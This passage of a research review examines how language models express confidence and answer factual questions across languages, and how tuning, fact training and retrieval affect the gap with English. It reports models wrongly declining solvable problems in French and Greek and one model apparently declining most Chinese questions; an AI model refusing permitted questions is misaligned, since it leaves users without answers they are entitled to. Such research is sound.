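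Strong wording was some indication that an answer was correct, since GPT-4o was right on 89% of its strongly worded English answers. It was almost no indication for the small Llama model. In French, 62.7% of that model's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 62.8% of all its answers.

Some of the difference in wording may reflect how people use each language. GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, and linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers do. A phrase that sounds unsure in translation may just be polite in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues tested how people respond to such phrases by recruiting 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in English and in their other language. Each question came with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's...", and participants chose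 whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. It is only a rough guide, because it assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, and it combines behaviour on geography questions with errors on exam questions. The comparison of languages is sounder, because the same people took part in both languages. The Japanese speakers relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, even when the answers were hedged. So a chatbot that hedges more in Japanese may not make its users more careful. The study left Mandarin out of this part because the models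 produced almost no weak hedges in it.

Speakers of different languages may also read different amounts of confidence into similar wording. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers at several levels of certainty in each of their seven languages. For each answer, native speakers then estimated the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to have in mind. On average, Japanese speakers gave a range of 34% to 60%, and Italian speakers gave 47% to 69%. Japanese speakers read the most certain answers as less confident than any other group did. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain answers as more confident than the other groups did.

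These answers were meant to express the same certainty but weren't translations of each other. GPT-5 mini may have written weaker phrases in Japanese, so the results don't prove that speakers of different languages read the same hedge differently. Only seven to ten people rated each answer. The results also don't conflict with the reliance study, because a person can think an answer sounds fairly unsure and still use it.

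Every language in these two studies except Hindi has a Wikipedia with more than a million articles. Neither study had anyone read hedges in languages such as Yorùbá or Swahili, where poor coverage might matter most.

### What instruction tuning does

Instruction tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of questions and good answers. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small models on standard sets of examples and tested them on exam questions in up to 42 languages. In Yorùbá, which wasn't in the tuning data, accuracy stayed the same after tuning but confidence rose.

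The size of the effect varied by model. On the test with 42 languages, tuning on one set of examples raised Gemma2-2B's average accuracy from 33% to 37%, but its calibration error rose from 5 to 32 points. Llama-3.1-8B, tuned on the same examples, gained less than one point of accuracy, and its calibration error rose from 2 to 7 points. Mistral-7B was an exception on a second test, where it became more accurate and slightly better calibrated.

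The Yorùbá result supports the earlier suggestion that tuning can make a model sound confident regardless of what Wikipedia contains. The model became more overconfident in Yorùbá between the two tests, even though the Yorùbá Wikipedia lost no articles. Thin coverage could still have lowered the model's initial accuracy in Yorùbá.

Huang and colleagues used label smoothing to reduce the problem. In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the correct next token and 0 for every other. With smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct token is about 0.9, and the remaining probability is spread over all the tokens, so training rewards extreme confidence less. Smoothing cut Gemma's 32-point error to about 4 points with almost no loss of accuracy and without any Yorùbá training data. Huang and colleagues didn't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether smoothing makes a model's confidence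 better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models' internal probabilities less well calibrated but better at ranking answers. It also improved the calibration of the confidence that models stated in words, perhaps because tuned models are better at following the request to state it.

### Reading confidence from earlier layers

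Zhou and colleagues found a signal that can improve both calibration and ranking. A model normally produces its answer from its last layer. The researchers applied the same output step to every earlier layer and recorded the probability each layer assigned to the final answer. Calibration was best at the last layer in English but somewhat earlier in most other languages, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3. The researchers suspect that English-centred training adapts the last layers to English, but they haven't tested this by changing the training.

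For each language, the method averages the confidence of the layers that were better calibrated than the last one on practice questions. On new exam questions, LLaMA3's average calibration error fell from 22% to 6%, and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Earlier layers may rank the answers differently from the last layer, so using them can change the AUROC, which Platt scaling can't do. With Aya, a model built for many languages, the error fell from 24% to 11%, but the AUROC hardly changed.

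LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language. Lowering every model's confidence in small languages would therefore make some models worse calibrated.

The gains were much smaller on open factual questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. On these, the method lowered LLaMA3's calibration error outside English from 26% to 21% but raised it in English from 16% to 18%. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, as well as practice questions with known answers in each language. Such questions may be scarce in Yorùbá.

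### Declining to answer

A model can also use its uncertainty to decide when to abstain. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) credits Feng and colleagues (2024) with the first study of abstention across languages. They had models give feedback on their own answers in several languages before deciding whether to abstain. This could help when a model knows a fact in English but gets it wrong in Yorùbá, because feedback in another language might expose the mistake. It should help less with a fact the model has never learned in any language. According to Grimbly, Feng and colleagues also found that the confidence models state in low-resource languages can be nearly the same for every question, which leaves no basis for choosing when to abstain.

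More abstention isn't always better, because models may also decline questions that have answers. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek, with a prompt warning that some might have no solution. Gemma-4-31B and two Qwen3 models flagged the unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but wrongly declined more of the solvable ones in French and Greek. Llama-Krikri-8B, a model adapted to Greek, abstained most in Greek on both solvable and unsolvable problems. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have declined most of MSQA's Chinese questions, so it may similarly decline factual questions it should answer.

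A small model can pass doubtful questions to a larger one instead of declining them. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured how well low confidence picked out the errors that the larger model would correct, on the same scale as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.71 for identifying a text's topic and 0.61 for reading comprehension, but only 0.51 for questions of knowledge and reasoning. The small models were often confident when they were wrong. With one confidence cutoff for all four languages, the share of questions passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Giving each language the same quota removed that difference with little loss of overall accuracy, but it couldn't make low confidence a better sign of a wrong answer.

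## Whether training on grounded facts narrows or widens the gap

If a model does badly in Yorùbá, developers can train it on more facts, such as those in Wikidata and Wikipedia. Whether this narrows the gap with English depends partly on how we measure the gap. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% in English and from 30% to 45% in Yorùbá. The absolute gap falls from 50 points to 45. But the error rate falls from 20% to 10% in English and from 70% to 55% in Yorùbá, so Yorùbá speakers go from getting 3.5 times as many wrong answers as English speakers to getting 5.5 times as many.

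Both figures are right. The absolute gap is the number of extra wrong answers a Yorùbá speaker gets per 100 questions compared with an English speaker. The ratio is the Yorùbá error rate divided by the English one, so it rises easily once the English rate is close to zero. With error rates of 1% in English and 10% in Yorùbá, the ratio is 10, though the gap is only 9 points. Both measures can also fall because training has made the English answers less accurate, so they mean little without the accuracy in each language.

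### From a Wikidata statement to a training example

The simplest method is to write the database out as text. *Common Corpus* (2025), a public collection of training text, does this for all of Wikidata. It replaces the identifiers in each statement with labels, producing lines such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". It places all the available translations of an entry one after another so that a model might learn to connect them. The text therefore covers languages as unevenly as Wikidata's labels do.

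Developers can also turn statements into questions. *Few-Shot Multilingual Open-Domain QA from 5 Examples* (2025) collects statements in each target language and has a language model write the questions, because questions made from fixed templates all sound alike. For questions whose answer is "no", it swaps one part of a true statement for a very similar item and checks that Wikidata doesn't contain the result. As in the SWORD test, some of these "false" statements are probably true facts that Wikidata lacks, and a model trained on them would learn to deny those facts. The risk is greatest for subjects on which Wikidata has little data.

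Training all of a model's weights on such examples can make it forget other things. Many researchers therefore freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages with Knowledge Graphs via Adapters* (2024) trains one adapter on sentences made from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts, and another on Wikipedia, then combines the two. LoRA is now the most common kind of adapter, and von Rad and colleagues used it in the most detailed experiment on Wikidata facts.

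### Wikidata questions in twelve languages

Von Rad and colleagues trained two models on PolyFact, their set of multiple-choice questions. The training set covers 56,324 facts, each in 12 languages, and the test set covers 2,039 different facts. Training therefore couldn't directly teach the test answers, so any gains come mostly from the models making better use of what they had already learned.

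Where Wikidata lacked a label, a language model translated the name. The researchers had an AI model review the 7,708 riskiest labels, and it judged 3.6% of them wrong. The rate was highest in Swahili, at 6.9%. Typically, the translating model had treated a proper name as an ordinary word. In an early version of the questions, always picking the option that was most often the right answer elsewhere would have scored 70%. A model could have learned this shortcut and improved in every language without knowing any more facts. The researchers replaced the wrong options, which cut the shortcut's score to 29%, close to chance.

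They compared four kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model the right answer in each language.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer in all 12 languages and rewards right answers, with a bonus if all 12 are right.
- CM-Align uses the model's English behaviour as a guide for the other languages.
- DCO, which Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduced, pushes the model to rank the possible answers alike in different languages.

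The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B in English and Swahili.

| Training | English | Swahili | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 34.7% | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| SFT | 75.4% | 40.5% | 35.0 | 2.42 |
| GRPO | 73.4% | 37.9% | 35.5 | 2.33 |
| CM-Align | 73.1% | 36.1% | 37.1 | 2.38 |
| DCO | 72.0% | 41.2% | 30.8 | 2.10 |

Every method made the model more accurate in both English and Swahili, but all except DCO widened the gap between them, both in points and as a ratio. DCO narrowed the gap by 3 points and left the ratio about the same. SFT also widened the average gap between English and the 11 other languages, from 18.9 to 19.2 points, and raised the ratio from 1.60 to 1.78.

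The results change when the model has to write the answer instead of choosing it. Von Rad and colleagues also tested this with KLAR, which includes ten languages that were not in the training data. OLMo-2, the other model in the table, was trained mostly on English text, while Qwen was trained on many languages.

| Model and training | English | Ten untrained languages | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
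|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 75.8% | 35.8% | 40.0 | 2.65 |
| Qwen, SFT | 75.4% | 39.9% | 35.5 | 2.44 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 78.4% | 44.0% | 34.4 | 2.59 |
| Qwen, translated talks | 56.5% | 23.8% | 32.7 | 1.75 |
| OLMo, none | 62.9% | 13.3% | 49.6 | 2.34 |
| OLMo, GRPO | 73.8% | 19.2% | 54.6 | 3.08 |

GRPO narrowed the gap for Qwen on both measures and widened it for OLMo on both. OLMo's accuracy rose from 7.9% to 20.7% in Arabic and from 62.9% to 73.8% in English, so the absolute gap between them shrank by only 2 points. Von Rad and colleagues write that GRPO compressed the spread between OLMo's strongest and weakest languages, but they base this on relative gains, which were 162% in Arabic and 17% in English largely because Arabic started much lower. Relative gains in Japanese and Chinese were also much larger than in English, yet the absolute gaps between English and those two languages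 grew.

Some of the losses occurred because Wikidata records some English names as labels in other languages, so GRPO rewarded the model for answering in English. Proper names were the answers to 61% of the questions that got worse in Russian, 76% in French and 73% in Spanish.

GRPO's reward also discourages the model from honestly admitting ignorance. The model gains a point for the right option, gets nothing for a wrong one, and loses half a point for a reply that matches none of the options, which Von Rad and colleagues count as a hallucination. "I don't know" matches none of the options, so it would score half a point less than a wrong answer.

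### Continued training on ordinary text

A model can also learn from more running text in a language. In the Persian experiment described earlier, Oji and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 26.0% to 46.6% in Persian and fell from 55.2% to 52.6% in English. The gap shrank from 29.2 points to 6.0, and the error ratio fell from 1.65 to 1.13. Nearly nine-tenths of the reduction in the gap came from the gain in Persian, and the rest came from forgetting in English.

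This is the clearest narrowing in any of these studies, and it depended heavily on the text mentioning the right subjects. When the researchers removed every Persian sentence that named those subjects, the gap was 19.2 points and the ratio 1.40. Prior training in English also helped. A model trained from scratch on the full Persian text got only 35.0% of the Persian questions right, and starting from the English model instead added 11.6 points.

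Training on more text in a language doesn't guarantee such gains, since the two models adapted to African languages in the NaijaFacts study still scored poorly on Nigerian facts.

Training on translated text can narrow the gap while making a model less accurate. Before some of their other experiments, von Rad and colleagues trained their models on about 235 million tokens of parallel text, mostly TED talks with their translations. In the table above, this produced the narrowest gap for Qwen on both measures, because accuracy fell more in English (19 points) than in the other languages (12 points).

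Qwen seems to have kept its knowledge despite the drop in accuracy. Its English score on the multiple-choice test rose slightly after the same training, from 68.6% to 70.4%. Von Rad and colleagues think the talks disturbed how the model writes answers. Adding SFT on Wikidata questions afterwards gave Swahili its best multiple-choice score, 48.6%, and narrowed the gap with English to 26.5 points. But that model got only 50.9% of the free-form questions right in English, compared with 75.8% for the original, a drop that the multiple-choice results don't show.

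### Facts taught in English and tested in Tamil

Most facts that a developer might add are available in English, so it would help if a model could learn them in English and use them in other languages. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CCL-XCoT* with questions about Singaporean culture. They trained small models on English questions and answers, then asked them 500 questions in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language experts passed an answer only if it was complete and had no errors, a stricter rule than most studies use.

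Ordinary fine-tuning on the English material hardly worked. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B gave a clean answer to 4% of the questions in Chinese, 18% in Malay and 2% in Tamil. More than 90% of the bad answers in Tamil had nothing to do with the question.

Zheng and colleagues then added two steps. Before teaching the model the facts, they trained it on pairs of sentences, and later paragraphs, that mean the same thing in English and another language, so that its internal representations of each pair became more alike. They also trained it to work through and answer each question in English before replying in the language of the question. The Llama model's share of clean answers rose to 74% in Chinese, 63% in Malay and 55% in Tamil.

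The paper reports English scores only for the final model (94%) and for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B without the special training (85%). In Tamil, the large model scored 24%, 61 points below its English score, while the small trained model scored 55%, 39 points below. The trained model has the smaller gap in points, but its error rate is 7.5 times as high in Tamil as in English, compared with 5.1 times for the large model. Because the models also differ in size, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

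The remaining errors also became harder to spot. In Chinese and Malay, they were mostly details such as a wrong year or road name in an otherwise good answer. A Tamil speaker can ignore a reply about the wrong subject, but has little chance of noticing one wrong date. The remaining errors can therefore mislead people more often than their number suggests, unless the model also marks the details as uncertain.

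### Rewarding supported claims, or agreement

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely. It can reduce honesty if people prefer confident answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard method, raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B from 18.2% to 23.8%. A version that takes factual accuracy into account cut the rate from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 29.0% to 15.4% for Llama 3 8B. These are overall rates, and no known version of the experiment gives results for each language.

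The closest related evidence is about summarization. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes mFACT, which translates the judgments of English fact-checking programs into other languages and uses them to grade training examples. Giving less weight to unfaithful examples reduced hallucinations across six languages. But a summary only has to match the text the model is given, so this result is weak evidence about facts the model must recall.

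Other multilingual methods reward correct answers or agreement between languages, without requiring a source. Liu and colleagues tested DCO on nine models. The table gives results for five of these models, trained on human-annotated answers, on exam questions that people had translated into 14 languages.

| Model | English | Other languages | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5% → 80.1% | 58.1% → 71.6% | 14.4 → 8.5 | 1.52 → 1.43 |
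| Gemma3-12B | 70.1% → 71.3% | 62.3% → 65.2% | 7.8 → 6.1 | 1.26 → 1.21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.6% → 79.4% | 67.3% → 71.6% | 9.3 → 7.8 | 1.40 → 1.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 64.6% | 45.8% → 54.7% | 11.5 → 9.9 | 1.27 → 1.28 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 59.8% → 62.5% | 52.9% → 55.5% | 6.9 → 7.0 | 1.17 → 1.19 |

DCO narrowed the gap on both measures in three of these five models. Ordinary DPO on the same answers did about as well, with Qwen2.5-14B reaching 80.3% in English and 72.0% in the other languages. Even without the human-annotated answers, DCO closed nearly as much of that model's gap, reaching 76.5% in English and 67.7% in the other languages, a gap of 8.8 points. Much of the original gap in that model was evidently not due to missing facts.

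DCO works by combining the model's own probabilities from two languages. After ideal training, the probability of an answer in one language is proportional to

(probability in that language) × (probability of the translated answer in the other language)^β

where β controls how much the other language counts. Suppose β is 1 and the question has only two possible answers. The model gives Cambridge 80% and Oxford 20% in English, and 40% and 60% in Swahili. Multiplying gives 0.32 for Cambridge and 0.12 for Oxford, or 73% and 27% once they add up to 100%. The model now answers "Cambridge" in both languages.

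The same rule can make a model overconfident. If it gives Cambridge 70% in both languages, the products are 0.49 and 0.09, and its confidence rises to 84%. That would be reasonable if the English and Swahili answers were independent evidence, but both come from the same model and often draw on the same text. A model that was right on 70% of such questions before training would still be right on 70% of them, and would now be overconfident by 14 points. This follows from the formula, but measuring how far it happens in practice would require a calibration test.

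Making a model's answers agree across languages can also spread errors. When von Rad and colleagues applied DCO to OLMo, the share of facts on which it gave the right answer in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, but the share on which it gave the same wrong answer in all 12 also rose, from 1.5% to 4.1%. Someone who checks a doubtful answer by asking again in another language would get false reassurance more often.

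### What training on FactNet achieves

Shen and colleagues tested FactNet as training material for two tasks. In one, graph completion, a program receives part of a statement, such as Douglas Adams and "place of birth", and ranks the items that could complete it. Each ranking scores one divided by the rank of the right answer, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1, and the final score is the average.

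The program SimKGC, which reads short descriptions of each item, scored 0.312 for the top tier of languages and 0.271 for the lowest, which is 87% of the top-tier score. When trained only on English descriptions, it kept 78% of its English performance in the middle tier and 64% in the lowest. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph's shared structure helps knowledge transfer between languages. The drop from 87% to 64% in the lowest tier also suggests that training on text in the smaller languages helps, although the two percentages may not share the same baseline.

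Graph completion is weak evidence about honesty because its purpose is to guess. A program that has learned that people who studied in Lagos were often born in Nigeria scores well by ranking Nigeria first, whether or not anyone has recorded where this person was born. An honest chatbot would have to say that this was a guess, but the program can't, because it must always produce a ranking and never writes a sentence in any language. It can also score well by copying. A similar program scored 0.351 when the descriptions still contained passages that revealed the answer, and 0.298 when those passages were removed.

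The second task, claim checking, is more relevant. Shen and colleagues trained a checker on FactNet claims in ten large languages and tested it on languages in which it had seen no claims. For comparison, they machine-translated the same claims into each test language and trained an identical checker on the translations. They scored both checkers by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each possible verdict and runs from 0 to 1.

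| Language | Trained on translated claims | Trained on FactNet claims |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.351 | 0.437 |
| Turkish | 0.372 | 0.448 |
| Vietnamese | 0.374 | 0.451 |
| Hindi | 0.389 | 0.458 |
| Polish | 0.398 | 0.461 |
| Indonesian | 0.401 | 0.472 |
| Dutch | 0.421 | 0.483 |

The average gain was 7.5 points, and 7.3 on a second set of claims in five of these languages. There is no English score, so neither measure of the gap with English can be calculated. The difference between the best and worst of the seven languages shrank from 7.0 points to 4.6. Shen and colleagues attribute the gains to bad translations, which can turn a true training claim into a false one.

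All seven languages have more than 100,000 Wikipedia articles, and a score below 0.5 is still poor. The figures also don't show how good the checker was before it saw any FactNet claims. They support the narrower conclusion that a developer with good claims in a few large languages may do better to use those claims as they are than to translate them.

### A correction that adds no facts

If a model has already learned a fact but fails to express it, more training on facts may be unnecessary. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RoSh, short for "rotation and shift", which changes a model's activations as it runs without changing its weights.

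Researchers gave eight open models 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The models judged each claim with a single word, and the researchers scored how much more each model favoured "true" over "false". They then calculated the AUROC, which measures how well that score ranks true claims above false ones. The average AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, little better than chance.

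RoSh assumes that the model represents truth in Arabic much as it does in English, but in a different direction. Each claim can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper. In English, true claims lie on the right and false ones on the left, and the model's last step uses only the left-right position. In Arabic, true claims lie at the top and false ones at the bottom. The two groups are just as far apart, but the last step can't separate them because they differ only in height. Rotating the Arabic sheet a quarter turn clockwise would put the true claims on the right and the false ones on the left, as in English.

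To find the rotation, Ahmad and colleagues ran 750 of the claims through the model in both languages. At a chosen layer, they moved the centre of the Arabic points onto the centre of the English ones, then calculated the rotation that best aligned the Arabic claims with their English versions. They did this at up to three layers per language and tested the result on the other 750 claims. They didn't need to know which claims were true to calculate the rotation, but they used that information to choose the layers.

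With RoSh, the average AUROC outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859 while the English score stayed the same, so the gap fell from 0.046 to 0.011. Averaged over the models, RoSh closed 75% of the gap. If we treat the shortfall from a perfect AUROC as an error rate, the ratio of non-English to English error fell from 1.36 to 1.08. Llama-3B's Arabic score rose to 0.841, but DeepSeek-67B's rose only from 0.642 to 0.658.

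The two smallest of the eight models accounted for two-thirds of the total original gap. Before the correction, Qwen-32B was only 0.006 worse outside English, and Llama-70B was 0.014 worse. The correction therefore matters most for small models and much less for large ones, at least in these languages.

An arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to have produced RoSh's improvement, since all three controls scored below the untouched models. Outside English, the untouched models averaged 0.820 and RoSh averaged 0.853. A random rotation lowered the average to 0.658, and matching each Arabic claim to the wrong English one lowered it to 0.621. A more flexible adjustment that could also stretch and squash the points reached 0.786.

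### What it means when a gap closes without new facts

A rotation keeps the distances between points the same, so it can't add information about Arabic claims. Whatever RoSh recovered was already in the model. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they recovered correct answers by adjusting a model's internal numbers. For facts like these, a missing Arabic article can't fully explain a wrong verdict in Arabic, because the model had already learned enough from some source to judge the claim.

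Thin coverage may still contribute to the gap. Ahmad and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts truth from the model's internal activations. It scored 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. They conclude that slightly more than half of the original gap (0.026) comes from weaker internal representations outside English, which a rotation can't repair, and the rest (0.021) from the model's failure to use the representations it has. More training text in a language could help with either part, and might make the rotation unnecessary.

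The probe may also overstate how much factual knowledge the models contain. It could score well by learning which answers sound plausible, a shortcut like the one in the early version of PolyFact. The claims also favour facts that probably appeared in a model's English training data. The paper describes half the claims as the sort that fact-checkers handle, but all of them come from BMLAMA-53, a translated collection of general facts with names in many languages. All eight languages have large Wikipedias. Nobody has tried RoSh on a Yorùbá town that appears in one local article, and a model may have no representation of such a town for RoSh to rotate.

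RoSh repairs a failure of honesty, as defined at the start, because the model calls a claim false despite holding good evidence that it is true. A model that has never learned about a town, by contrast, is ignorant and should say that it doesn't know. The failure still isn't deception, since a mismatch between the model's internal representations of two languages explains the wrong verdict without any attempt to mislead. Teaching the model to express more doubt in Arabic would make it better calibrated, but letting it use the evidence it already has is the better remedy.

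A higher AUROC doesn't by itself make the verdicts reliable. A model that leans towards "true" in Arabic, as Llama 3.1 8B did in Korean, could rank every true claim above every false one and still call most of the false ones true. Ahmad and colleagues calculated accuracy by setting a separate cutoff for each language from the 750 practice claims, half of which were true. Average accuracy outside English then rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. A chatbot's users don't send it equal numbers of true and false claims, so a developer would have to find the right cutoff some other way.

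### Confidence after training

No known experiment measures calibration or abstention in each language before and after a model trains on facts from Wikipedia or Wikidata. The nearest evidence is from Huang and colleagues, who found that general instruction tuning raised confidence in Yorùbá without raising accuracy. Training on facts could do the same, because each example teaches both a fact, such as the founding date of a town, and a habit of answering that kind of question with no sign of doubt. The habit carries over to every similar question, although the fact helps with only one.

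An invented example shows how this could affect English and Yorùbá differently. A developer has 1,000 questions about Nigerian towns and trains the model on 100 of them in both languages. Afterwards the model gets 90 of those 100 right in each language and does no better than before on the other 900. But it now answers all 1,000 with 80% confidence.

| | English before | English after | Yorùbá before | Yorùbá after |
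|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 72% | 20% | 27% |
| Confidence | 75% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 53 |

The training narrows the gap on both measures, from 50 points to 45 in accuracy and from 2.67 to 2.61 in error ratio. But the model becomes far less honest in Yorùbá, while its honesty in English hardly changes. The training taught it to sound confident. This was usually justified in English, because it already knew most of the towns, but in Yorùbá it learned to sound sure about towns it barely knew.

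The size of the effect is made up, and a model might learn to be confident only about the towns it was trained on. But none of the accuracy results in this section could rule out the effect, including those where the gap narrowed.

Training data could instead include questions to which the right response is "I don't know". FactNet already has a third label for claims with insufficient evidence, which teaches a checker not to label a claim true or false without grounds. A chatbot's developer would first have to find out which questions the model can't answer correctly, testing each language separately. If the developer tested only in English, the model would learn to answer confidently in Yorùbá whenever it could recall the fact in English, even if it couldn't recall it in Yorùbá.

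## Whether looking facts up at answer time closes the gap

A model that never learned a Yorùbá town's founding date can still give it if a search system supplies the right page. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Suppose someone asks for the date in Yorùbá. The system goes through four steps, and each can go wrong:

1. An embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If that model has seen little Yorùbá, the numbers may resemble those of unrelated pages.
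2. The system searches the Wikipedia editions its developer has chosen. The Yorùbá edition may have no article on the town, and the English edition may not have one either.
3. The system ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the question's and keeps the top few, often five. A good Yorùbá passage may come sixth, behind English ones about other towns.
4. The language model reads those passages and answers. It may misread the Yorùbá passage, rely on the wrong one or reply in English.

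### Searching English Wikipedia in Twi

In *MargEmbed-Akan*, Annan, Aziz and Moore (2026) measured how much the language of a question affects the search. Eight embedding models searched 5,357 passages from English Wikipedia for the answers to 1,221 questions that native speakers had written in Twi. A model scored 100 on a question if it ranked the right passage first, 63 if second, 50 if third, and 0 if the passage was not in its top ten. The table gives average scores for five of the models.

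| Embedding model | Twi as written | Twi without ɛ and ɔ | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MargEmbed-Akan | 71.5 | 69.5 | 84.7 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 86.9 |
| AfriE5 | 66.6 | 61.5 | 85.2 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 53.4 | 53.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 51.3 | 49.4 | 82.4 |

Every model did worse in Twi than in English, by 13 to 33 points. Their English scores are so close together that a developer could not have predicted this from them. Many keyboards lack the Twi letters ɛ and ɔ, so people often type "e" and "o" instead, and this substitution lowered the score of Google's model by 4.6 points.

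The size of the Twi Wikipedia can't directly explain these losses, since all the passages were in English. Some of the loss can also be fixed without new articles. Annan and colleagues made MargEmbed-Akan by training AfriE5 for 34 minutes, mostly on English questions machine-translated into Twi, and gained 5 points. Searching the whole English Wikipedia would be harder than searching 5,357 passages, so scores in real use would probably be lower than those in the table.

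Searching documents in the language of the question doesn't avoid the problem. In the tests for *AfrIFact*, every embedding model still did better in English than it did on average across ten African languages.

### Which editions to search

*Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2025) compared several search strategies using three models from 2024. Searching only the Wikipedia edition in the language of the question raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points over answering from memory. Searching many editions at once added another 5 to 7 points. This second gain was larger in low-resource languages (6.6 to 8.4 points) than in high-resource ones (3.6 to 4.4), as one would expect if small editions often lack the answer. Translating the retrieved passages into English before giving them to the model added another 2 to 4 points.

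The simplest strategy is to translate the question into English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* with about 2,700 questions, searching both English Wikipedia and the edition in the user's language. They also tested their own method, DELTA, which combines the English translation with the original question and adds local names for the subject. The table gives results for Qwen3-235B, scored by the share of three-character sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's reply.

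| Language | Original question | English translation | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.8 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| Arabic | 47.8 | 55.1 | 62.6 |
| Japanese | 46.6 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| Thai | 40.7 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| Korean | 40.1 | 54.6 | 63.3 |
| Chinese | 37.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 |

The same model scored 70.1 on the questions in English, so the average gap between English and these six languages was 24 points with the original questions, 12 with translation and 7 with DELTA. By this measure, a better search removes most of the gap.

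The scores may overstate how well the method works, though. The six DELTA scores are within a point of each other, which would be surprising if the model had answered in six languages with different scripts. It may have answered mostly in English, which is little use to someone who reads only Thai. Scoring by three-character sequences also treats scripts differently, because a Chinese name may have only three characters, too few for partial credit.

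Differences in scoring may also explain why Ranaldi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about translating the question. GPT-4o scored 46.5% on one set of questions when it translated the question and searched only English pages, and 60.4% when it searched many editions and then translated the passages. Ranaldi and colleagues required the reply to contain the reference answer in the user's language, so a right answer in English would often have failed. They also left out the edition in the user's language when they translated the question, while Park and colleagues included it.

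Park and colleagues argue that English searches do well because the evidence is in English, not because models prefer the language. English Wikipedia had the passage marked as containing the answer for 73% of their queries, while each of the six editions in the table had it for 0.5% to 1.4%. These figures probably understate what the other editions contain, because the marks come from a dataset built on English Wikipedia, so a German article with the same answer might not count. Another of their experiments suggests that English also helps the model use the retrieved passages. When they kept those passages the same and only added an English version of the question, the average score rose from 63.1 to 71.6.

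### Searching FactNet instead of whole articles

Shen and colleagues tested whether FactNet makes a better search index than ordinary articles. One system searched FactNet's matched sentences, infobox fields and table cells, while the other searched raw Wikipedia text from the same date, cut into passages of up to 256 tokens. Both used the same embedding model and program for reading the results. The systems had to find evidence for or against claims from FEVER, an English fact-checking dataset. They were scored by F1, which drops when a system retrieves wrong evidence or misses right evidence.

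| Language group | Raw Wikipedia | FactNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.3 | 76.8 | 4.5 |
| Middle tier | 54.2 | 61.7 | 7.5 |
| Lowest tier | 38.1 | 47.3 | 9.2 |

Shen and colleagues' main text presents the 7.5-point gain as the result for cross-lingual queries in general, but in the full results that figure is for the middle tier only. The gap between English and the lowest tier shrank from 34.2 points with raw Wikipedia to 29.5 with FactNet. If we treat the shortfall from 100 as an error rate, however, the ratio of the lowest tier's error rate to that of English hardly changed, going from 2.2 to 2.3.

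The gain may come partly from FactNet's shorter passages, since a single matched sentence contains less irrelevant text than a 256-token passage. A third index of single Wikipedia sentences would show how much the links to Wikidata contribute. FactNet also can't supply facts that its matching program missed or that Wikipedia lacks. Shen and colleagues attribute 27% of the remaining errors to rare subjects for which FactNet has no evidence. Better evidence doesn't guarantee better answers. On the English claims, the share of correct verdicts rose by only 2.2 points, and the paper gives no such figure for the other tiers.

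### Which documents models find and cite
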